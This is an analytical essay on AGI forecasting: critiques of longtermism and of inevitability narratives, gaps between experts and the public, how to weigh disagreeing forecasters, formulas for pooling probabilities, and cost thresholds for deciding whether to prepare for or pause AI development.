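AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, published Müller and Spielkamp's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in 2025. The paper argues that long-range forecasts draw money and political effort away from problems such as discrimination by algorithms and the working conditions of people who train AI. It attributes this shift to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions.

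Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A 1% chance of extinction is then an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today and so outweighs any harm to them. The calculation also leaves out violations of people's rights, because nobody can say how many lives a violation is worth. Müller and Spielkamp call this an illusion of neutrality, because the calculation looks impartial but favours whichever moral views are easiest to put into numbers.

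Critics also object that AGI probabilities are personal judgements from polls, which is again a question of reliability. But the crowding-out argument depends on multiplying a probability of *extinction* by the value of future generations, and a timeline estimate doesn't involve that calculation. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 can reject longtermism, and may have more reason to fix unfair hiring software now, before companies use it for far more decisions.

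The evidence that long-term worries displace present ones is thin. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also mention a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Those examples show influence, but showing displacement would require knowing what the foundation and the senator would have done otherwise. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more direct example, in which a prediction about AGI is used to excuse a present harm. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, played down the climate costs of data centres on the grounds that people aren't organised enough to solve climate change anyway. AI Now reads this as a bet that AGI will solve it.

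The best test so far, however, suggests that the public can worry about AI's existential risk and its immediate harms at the same time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. This is decent evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle whether the debate diverts limited money and time in foundations and parliaments.

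### Whether dates make AGI look inevitable

In autumn 2024, the heads of two competing companies published essays about the future that AI would bring. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares them closely. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about a thousand words, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about ten thousand in a much more cautious tone. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

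1. The writer appears to step back from grand prophecy, and then prophesies.
2. The story of human progress makes AGI look like its natural next stage. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age".
3. The writer admits that there are risks, but the admission changes nothing that follows.
4. The company seems indispensable to the future in the essay, although the writer says nothing about its rivals or investors.

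Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and is open to the possibility of 1,000 years' worth. Barkett calls this range a "rhetorical anchor" because it makes the vision feel calculated even though no model produced it. Both essays present the poor and the sick as the people who will benefit most, but they had no part in deciding what the future should look like.

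This reading of two essays is persuasive, and Barkett is candid about its limits. The method examines what the texts do, so it cannot establish whether readers believed them. It also makes it hard to show that a writer isn't prophesying, since a bold claim counts as prophecy and a hedged one can count as a cleverer form of it. Barkett does offer a test, whether the hedge narrows any of the later claims, and thinks Amodei's opening disclaimers fail it. The essays present visions rather than probability estimates, so readers who apply the argument to surveys such as LEAP are again extending it themselves.

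The AI Now Institute makes the political version of the argument, which is that governments have an excuse to do nothing about today's AI if everyone believes that another company will build AGI whenever one holds back. It also points out that many researchers doubted the companies' story. In a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows that company leaders were not speaking for the whole field, although it predates the rapid progress of 2026 and this question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive.

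Müller and Spielkamp make the sharpest criticism of forecasts themselves. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, it becomes a fixed point that governments must plan around, instead of an outcome they could promote or avoid.

Some forecasts deserve this criticism more than others. The ESPAI's curves assign no probability to HLMI never arriving, and "50% by 2047" omits the survey's assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science. By contrast, LEAP's AGI question allows for AGI not arriving this century, and the AI Futures Project argues for a slowdown that would make its own dates wrong.

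A forecaster can show that the date of AGI depends partly on political choices by giving two estimates, such as 40% by 2030 if companies carry on as they are and 10% if the leading governments agree to limit training. Readers who see only "40% by 2030" may just wait to see what happens.

### How far insiders and the public differ

LEAP puts the same questions to experts and to its American public sample, so it can measure some of the gap between them.

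| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of the group expecting AI to have largely mastered the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity | 63% | 43% |
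| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs AI discovered | 25% | 15% |

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of all comparisons in the first three waves, and more in 21%. The only question in the table that has been largely answered is the one about FrontierMath, on which AI reached 94% in September 2026. The experts came closer than the public, but most of them were still far too cautious.

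The gap is wider when the insiders work for an AI company. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reports surveys of its own staff and of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the difference seems to come from how fast each group expects AI to improve, and ignorance of today's products can't explain much of it.

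The 91% could reflect inside knowledge, but it could also reflect who applies for jobs at Anthropic, who answers its surveys, or the effect of spending all day with colleagues who expect the same thing. Many of the staff also stand to gain financially if they are right. The survey can't separate these explanations. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, the month after the polling, which favours the staff's view.

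### When leaving people out makes a forecast worse

Cremer and Kemp concede that whether the techno-utopian view is representative "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". Similarly, how representative a group of forecasters is does not show whether its AGI dates are correct. Five engineers who went to the same university could forecast the date correctly while a perfectly representative assembly could miss it by thirty years.

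But being right about the date wouldn't entitle the engineers to decide what everyone else should do about it. A hydrologist may know best when a valley will flood, but the residents should still have a say in whether to build a dam or move. If a government restricts or subsidises AI because of a forecast that most citizens had no chance to question, they can reasonably call the decision illegitimate, even if the forecast was excellent. Much of the exclusion critique is best understood as a claim about legitimacy.

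Excluding people makes a forecast less accurate when they know something relevant that the panel doesn't. Suppose a panel of engineers is asked whether most hospitals will use AI to decide which patients to see first by 2032. They give a 90% chance that the technology will work and an 80% chance that most hospitals will adopt it if it does, which comes to 72%. Then a hospital manager joins, explains how long the last three computer systems took to get through procurement, staff negotiations and insurance, and persuades them to cut the 80% to 20%. The forecast falls to 18%. The manager's experience would not have changed the forecast if the question had been whether any laboratory would have such a system by 2032.

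Real forecasts have gone wrong in this way. Geoffrey Hinton's advice that people should stop training radiologists depended on how hospitals use radiologists as well as on how well machines read scans. The XPT experts greatly overestimated the carbon-removal industry. People who finance or run carbon-removal plants might have corrected them, though nobody tested this. In a smaller example, AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that their safeguards against misinformation didn't reliably recognise regional candidates. A local journalist might have noticed this sooner than a safety team in California.

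There is much less evidence that wider panels would have helped with questions about what AI can do. LEAP's four kinds of expert gave such similar answers that replacing a few experts from one profession with experts from another would hardly change the result. All four groups already follow AI closely, so this doesn't show that outsiders have nothing to add. But the public sample did include outsiders, and the public has been further off than the experts on recent AI progress. Fisher and Severini's call for wider expertise is therefore most convincing for forecasts of how AI will change society and least convincing for forecasts of next year's test scores.

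A diverse panel can also share a blind spot. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less. This happened in 2026. Adding more people who thought the same way would only have made the panel more confident in its mistake.

Müller and Spielkamp suspect that forecasters as a group may also neglect some routes to disaster because these have too many steps to model easily. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with some larger threat. They admit that their suspicion needs empirical research. A forecasting project could begin by asking specialists in democratic decline which early steps to watch for, and then asking the whole panel about those steps.

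### Remedies that people have tried

Asking the public is the simplest remedy, and LEAP does it on a large scale. It has given policymakers their first regular measure of how public expectations differ from those of experts. But the public panelists are all American and mostly answer questions that other people wrote.

LEAP gives respondents and the public some say in its questions. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its staff explain that they asked respondents to list, for example, AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common answers to build a forecasting question for the next wave. Anyone can also suggest a question through an online form. But the staff choose which suggestions to use, and picking the most common answers will tend to miss an answer that only one panelist knows enough to give.

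Outside critics, one of them writing under a pseudonym, also got the Forecasting Research Institute to stop presenting vote shares as probabilities. They could do this because the institute had published the exact wording of its questions. That kind of openness takes little effort, but it mainly helps people willing to read a long technical report to the end.

Other projects have asked citizens what they want from AI instead of what they expect. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list performed as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social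 categories. Public input therefore changed how the model behaved, but the company designed the exercise and had no obligation to use the results in its products.

The same year, the British organisation Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public for a People's Panel on AI. They attended events alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. The panel showed that people with no technical background could follow the arguments and reach a considered view within days. It had no formal power, and its influence on the summit is hard to detect.

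Neither exercise produced a forecast of AGI or was meant to. They address the complaint that citizens have no say in decisions, a problem that a better panel of forecasters can't fix. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) also want users, data workers and people affected by AI to help set research goals. They accept that technical complexity makes this difficult, but argue that working through the difficulty can reveal problems experts hadn't anticipated.

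A forecasting project could combine the two approaches by letting citizens chosen by lot write some of the questions. Care workers might ask when machines will handle half of the night shifts in nursing homes, and parents might ask when most schools will let AI mark final exams. Experts, superforecasters and the citizens could then forecast the answers, and everyone could later see who had been right.

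## Combining forecasts that conflict

A wider panel of forecasters brings in more knowledge and more disagreement. Three forecasters who have read the same reports may put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 2%, 10% and 60%. How a reader combines these estimates can matter as much as which forecasters they asked.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers usually start with a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One gets a share of $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should treat the two answers as roughly equally likely, which is called the conciliatory view. On this view, if two meteorologists with equal records study the same data and put the chance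 of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) uses an example about horse races to argue for giving equal weight to the opinions of equally good judges. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of close finishes, and one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that person will conclude that they were right about 70 times and the friend about 30 times, which makes them the better judge, even though nobody has told them who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that the person should have been only 50% confident each time.

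People don't have to compromise with every answer. If the friend in the restaurant says $450 each, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the other diner can more or less ignore it. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. But "I got $43, so you must be wrong" is not a good reason to dismiss an answer, because it relies on the calculation in dispute.

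Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference throws away the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. They average their estimates and get 80%. On the strictest conciliatory view, it is now reasonable for them to believe 80%, although neither had a good reason for a high number. Kelly thinks both the evidence and other people's opinions count, and that the opinions count for more as the number of independent judges grows. Even a mathematician with a correct proof should lose some confidence if many colleagues independently reject it. Philosophers are still arguing about this, though *More hope for conciliationism* notes that the conciliatory view has had a largely negative reception since its early days.

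The two sides differ less in what they advise an outsider. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80% may reasonably say 50%. They disagree when the outsider can also examine the reasons. Elga would have the outsider decide how likely each forecaster is to be right before hearing their answers, and then weight the answers accordingly. On this view, a reader should not decide that someone is reckless only after hearing them say "2027". Kelly's view gives the reader more reason to look at the arguments. For example, a reader who knows that Cotra's 2020 model badly underestimated algorithmic progress should not give equal weight to a forecast that still uses its figure. Kelly's approach works well when a reader can check such a premise. Elga's is safer when they can't, because they may otherwise prefer whichever argument they already liked.

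Elga also explains why the forecasters themselves seldom defer to one another. Two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion. Disagreements about AGI often involve related disputes too. Someone who thinks that benchmarks are misleading and that fast-growing technologies soon level off won't expect a person who rejects both claims to be as reliable about timelines. Elga still thinks people should defer to others much more than they do. An outsider with no firm views on the related questions has even less reason to dismiss either side.

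### Formulas for pooling

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. It makes sense only if the forecasts are for the same event and deadline, so nobody can pool the LEAP and AI Futures Project dates as they stand. These are the usual methods:

- **Mean:** add the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasts.
- **Median:** take the middle forecast.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). Multiply the odds of all n forecasts together and take the nth root. Convert the result, O, back into a probability, O / (1 + O).
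- **Extremising:** raise O to a power greater than 1 before converting it back. This pushes the result further from 50%.

For forecasts of 2%, 10% and 60%, the odds are about 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0034, and the cube root of that is 0.150, which converts to a probability of 0.150 / 1.150, or about 13%. The last column of the table shows the result if the lowest forecast is 0.2% instead.

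| Method | 2%, 10%, 60% | 0.2%, 10%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 6.5% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 2.5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If the lowest forecast is 0.2% instead of 2%, the mean barely changes, the median doesn't change, and the geometric mean of odds falls by half. This sensitivity is an advantage if the lowest forecaster knows something that rules the event out, but a drawback if they are just overconfident.

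The mean of the probabilities is exactly right if one forecaster has the correct probability and the reader has no idea which. Suppose one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today, and another says one in a billion. The mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 32,000. Anyone who thinks the first engineer might well be right should stay off the bridge. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which two experts say 10% and 1% and the listener doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

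The geometric mean of odds suits a group in which everybody has part of the truth. If the forecasters agree on how strong new evidence is, it also gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose all three agree that a new result is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as it is if AGI isn't. Each then triples their odds, which triples the pooled odds and raises the pooled probability from 13% to 31%. Applying the evidence directly to the pooled 13% also gives 31%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating before averaging gives 38%, but averaging before updating gives 49%.

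Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the person who said 60% gave the new result a higher probability than the others did, and so should now get more weight. If the reader reweights the forecasters by how well each predicted the result, their updated forecasts also average 49%.

For AGI dates, the geometric mean has a drawback that a single yes-or-no question doesn't reveal. Take two invented forecasters:

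| AGI arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| 2031–2050 | 49% | 10% |
| Later or never | 1% | 80% |

If the question is only whether AGI arrives by 2030, the geometric mean of odds is 25%. If a survey instead pools all three rows, by taking the geometric mean of each and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, the chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 42%, even though the individual forecasts are the same. The arithmetic mean is 30% both ways, which is a strong reason to use it for whole timelines.

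The median is useful when some answers may be typing errors, jokes or attempts to move the result. But it ignores how far away the other answers are, so it would still be 10% if the forecaster who said 60% had said 99%.

Extremising makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that favours AGI by 4 to 1. Each says 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, which is what squaring the pooled odds gives. But if both had seen the *same* piece of evidence, 80% would be right and extremising would be a mistake. AGI forecasters share most of their public evidence, so there is little reason to extremise their forecasts much.

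Tests on settled questions slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. The best power for extremising was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Powers in that range would turn the 13% in the worked case into anything from 10% to 0.06%.

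On 847 settled Metaculus questions, the mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130 (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, a larger gain than changing the formula produced. Extremising with a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

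When most forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by three percentage points or less, so the choice between them usually matters little. They differ more when some forecasts are close to zero, which is common for p(doom) and for AGI within the next year or two.

### How the choice of average produced a 1.6% risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by a forum writer called Froolow, estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, once someone has built AGI, at about 1.6%, compared with the foundation's own estimate of 15%. These are estimates of p(doom), not timelines, but anyone who pools AGI dates must also decide how to combine conflicting estimates.

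Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps towards catastrophe, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. The steps included safe AGI being much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looked attractive to use, and AGI gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

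So the respondents were considerably more worried than the headline figure suggests. Froolow arrived at 1.6% by generating many synthetic forecasts, each combining answers to the six questions from across the survey. The answers are multiplied together, so a single low one is enough to make the product low. About a third of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

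A critic pointed out that the ordinary mean of the same synthetic forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high. The choice of average accounts for that difference, and the rest of the gap, from 9.65% to 18.7%, comes from how Froolow built the synthetic forecasts. The critic argued that the mean is the right basis for a bet. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and a person who relied on it would expect to lose $11 and turn the bet down.

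The critic is right, because Froolow's main argument was that humanity lives in either a low-risk or a high-risk world and doesn't know which, and the mean is the correct average in that situation. Froolow replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. The point about the spread is a good one, but the 1.6% doesn't follow from it. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind this is would be worth a lot of money.

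Mixing different people's answers can also distort the result. Suppose there are two steps, and one person gives 90% to both while another gives 10% to both. Their own forecasts are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Pairing each person's answer on one step with the other person's answer on the other step adds two forecasts of 9%, which neither would accept, and lowers the average to 25%. People who are worried about one step in an argument about AI are often worried about the next one too, so this could matter in practice.

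### When one number hides two camps

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median worried participant initially put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The mean of these figures is about 13%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.8%. Neither is close to what a typical member of either group believed, so publishing only one of them would hide the disagreement.

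A pooled number can also hide how a forecast is likely to change. Suppose five forecasters think current methods can't produce AGI and give it about a 5% chance by 2030, while five others think they can and give it about 65%. Their mean is 35%, the same as if all ten had said 35% because they expected moderately fast progress. But in the divided group, strong evidence about current methods should move the mean towards 5% or 65%. A reader who sees only the mean wouldn't know to expect that jump, though the forecasters could have predicted it.

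Reporting two camps separately is worthwhile when the gap between them is much wider than the spread within each and someone can name the question that divides them. Three forecasts of 2%, 10% and 60% are too few to show whether such camps exist. The 60% might represent a large group or one unusual person, so it is best to print all three. With a larger panel, a reader needs the number of forecasters and the range of the middle half of the forecasts as well as the average. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, also recommend stating how much confidence an estimate deserves.

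### Whose forecast should count for more

The simple formulas give every forecaster equal weight, but a reader may have good reasons not to. If the person who said 60% gets twice the weight of each of the others, the mean rises from 24% to 33%. If they get half the weight, it falls to 17%. The weights can move the answer by more than the choice between the mean and the geometric mean does. Because it is easy to pick weights that give a welcome result, Elga's advice to settle them before seeing the forecasts is especially useful here.

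The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A layperson who can't follow the technical arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is weak evidence, because some people are good at debating. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can settle disputes between experts at all.

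The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a well-known way of weighting experts by their records. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of falling above the high one. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice.

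Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If the misses are evenly spread, an expert with four misses in 20 scores about 0.6, and one with ten misses scores about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Calibration scores vary so much more than narrowness scores that narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

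An organiser could easily write test questions about next year's benchmark scores and AI revenue, and Cooke's weights would then be a sensible way to pool forecasts of similar quantities. The weights would be much harder to justify for AGI, because accuracy on short-term questions has so far been almost no help in judging whose AGI date to trust. Errors on different AI questions also tend to be correlated, so one wrong guess about the pace of progress could make a forecaster fail Cooke's test.

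Weighting forecasts by relevant expertise looks easier. *Trusting experts*, by Lewis and Habryka, discusses identifying the most relevant classes of expert and following an idealised consensus of them. For AGI, different classes are relevant to different parts of the question. An engineer may know whether a laboratory could build a system by 2032, and an economist may know how quickly firms would adopt it. Averaging their overall forecasts would give the engineer's guess about firms as much weight as the economist's. It is better to multiply the engineers' probability that the system exists by the economists' probability that firms adopt it if it exists.

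### Ten copies of one forecast

Suppose a modelling group publishes a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and nine commentators repeat it. Two other people, working separately, each arrive at 10%. If we count everyone, the mean of ten forecasts of 60% and two of 10% is 52%. If we count each independent source once, the mean of one forecast of 60% and two of 10% is 27%. The median falls even more, from 60% to 10%.

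Goldman proves that copies of a forecast shouldn't count. The value of an expert's opinion depends on how many times more likely the expert is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose that ratio is 3 for the model, and that a reader begins with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. After the model's forecast, the odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. A commentator who would repeat the forecast whether it was right or wrong has a ratio of 1, so any number of such commentators would leave the odds unchanged. Ten independent forecasters, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049 and make the reader almost certain.

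Most people who borrow a forecast check it a little. Suppose each of the nine commentators would always repeat a correct forecast but would independently reject a wrong one 5% of the time. Each repetition then multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.95, and all nine together multiply them by about 1.6. This brings the reader's probability to 54%, and the ten forecasts together carry about as much weight as 1.4 independent ones.

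In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle clearly fails at least when someone is good at telling reliable models from unreliable ones, because their decision to repeat a model's forecast is then evidence for it. Readers should therefore ask why people repeated a forecast as well as whether they did.

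People's forecasts can share a source even if no one copied anyone else's number. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that a student who believes something because a teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

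AI researchers who learned about timelines from the same few reports are in a similar position. The AI Futures Project and Cotra, for example, both relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. If METR misjudged the doubling, both would be wrong. Both also added their own assumptions, but a reader who treats METR, Cotra and the AI Futures Project as three separate confirmations that AI research has sped up is counting one investigation three times.

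### Private knowledge and financial interests

Company leaders' private information is a reason to give their forecasts more weight, but their financial interest is a reason to give them less. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs that shows how large the effect of such an interest can be. In that research, 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

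A reader can discount a forecast from someone who stands to gain from it without assuming that the person is lying. Suppose a chief executive would announce "AGI within three years" 90% of the time if the company's internal evidence supported it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. The announcement multiplies the odds that the evidence supports the claim by only 1.5, so a reader who starts at 30% should go up to 39%. An employee with the same information and nothing to gain might say it 80% of the time if the evidence supported it and 20% if it didn't. That would multiply the odds by four and raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 63%.

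The discount shouldn't apply equally to everything the executive says, since forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest deserve close attention. On the same assumptions, the executive would decline to make the announcement only 10% of the time if the evidence supported it and 40% of the time if it didn't. Silence, or an admission of delay, divides the odds by four and lowers the reader's probability from 30% to about 10%.

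These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. Leaders' recent forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic, which suggests that the discount should be modest for the near future. Leaders' forecasts also aren't independent. Hassabis and Legg co-founded the same laboratory and presumably see many of the same internal results, so their two forecasts should count for more than one independent forecast but less than two.

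Other forecasters have interests too. Campaigners raise money by warning of danger, and a well-known sceptic would find it embarrassing to change sides. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, because the experts a layperson might ask for a second opinion share them. AI researchers and AI safety researchers disagree about much, but both get funding more easily if people think powerful AI is coming soon.

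The best remedy is to get the private information from someone who doesn't profit from the forecast. METR's team partly provided this when it examined Anthropic's internal data. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they no longer have to rely on the company's interpretation of it.

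## Using forecasts with scenarios and qualitative evidence

After carefully combining conflicting forecasts, people still have to decide what to do about the result. It helps to start with the decision, because many decisions need only a rough probability, and some would be the same whichever forecaster is right.

### How likely AGI has to be before preparing pays

Suppose a government could prepare for an intelligence explosion by hiring people to test advanced models and helping companies protect those models from theft. Let C be the cost of preparing, and L the loss if the explosion comes and nobody has prepared. Let r be the share of that loss that preparing would prevent, and p the probability of the explosion. Preparing saves p × r × L on average, so it pays if that is more than C:

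p > C / (rL)

With the invented values C = 1, L = 20 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%. The government should prepare whether experts put the probability of AGI at 15% or 60%, so it doesn't need them to resolve that disagreement. An official who thinks nobody can estimate the probability may still be willing to say whether it is above 10%.

People who agree about p can still have different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently, which means they would use different values for C and L. Forecasters have no special authority over those values, which is one reason to involve the public.

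### Two decisions, one disagreement

In their November 2026 conversation, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about a feedback loop in which better AIs use a fixed pool of computing power and data more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. Erdil doubts the evidence is strong enough to expect this loop to run for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20% in Patel's transcript, though the introduction gives his estimate as around 20%. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

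This table applies the invented values to their forecasts. It also includes a pause in AI development, which costs three times as much as preparing and, for simplicity, prevents the same share of the loss.

| | Preparing (C = 1) | Pausing (C = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 30% |
| Average gain at Erdil's 10–20% | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 |
| Average gain at Kokotajlo's 50% or more | 4 or more | 2 or more |

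Kokotajlo and Erdil should both prepare, although Erdil would only break even at the bottom of his range. They agreed on this. According to Patel, they thought the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that civilisation needs a sensible plan on either view. But whether to pause depends on that difference. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

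Other forecasters give probabilities close to the invented threshold for pausing. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, says there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. At one in three, a pause that sacrifices 3 units yields an average net gain of only a third of a unit. Anyone deciding whether to support such a pause has good reason to care whether Christiano's forecast or Erdil's is more accurate.

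Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about L, because they differ on how well very powerful AIs would treat people and on how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly nice. If L were 100 instead of 20, the threshold for pausing would fall to 6%, and even Erdil's 10% would justify a pause. If L were 5, the threshold for preparing would rise to 40%, and pausing would not be worthwhile even if the explosion were certain. So two people with the same timeline can disagree about a pause because they expect different consequences.

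### What people know that isn't a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive gives an estimate of p but not of C, L or r. Estimates of those come mostly from people who know how institutions and technologies work.

Institutional knowledge matters most for r. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that move with the worker take years of legislative and administrative work. An official who has set up such a scheme knows that a government that waits until AI starts to eliminate jobs would prevent much less of the harm, which even a perfect forecast of AGI would not show.

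When forecasters explain the mechanism behind a forecast, people know what evidence to look for. Readers need Erdil's description of the feedback loop, not just his 10–20% estimate, to see what would change that estimate. If AIs kept finding ways to get far more from the same computing power, with no sign of the gains running out, he would have reason to raise it.

Historical analogies can suggest outcomes that a trend line leaves out. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, partly because factories had to reorganise around it. AI's small effect on economic statistics so far is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay small. The analogy could mislead, though, because a sufficiently capable AI could help people install it, which electricity could not do.

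Careful thought can also add an option that nobody has considered. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives a Cold War example. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers, but each needed proof that the other had complied. Someone eventually worked out that each side could saw bombers in half and leave the pieces where the other's spy planes would see them. A forecaster who estimated the chance of a verifiable agreement before anyone had thought of this would probably have given too low a number. Proposals for verifying an AI treaty may be at a similar stage.

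Researchers' accounts of their own work are often the earliest evidence of a change, but they can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Qualitative evidence has other weaknesses, including vagueness. Nobody can score a claim that AI will "soon" change medicine "profoundly", so the person who made it can't learn from it whether they tend to exaggerate.

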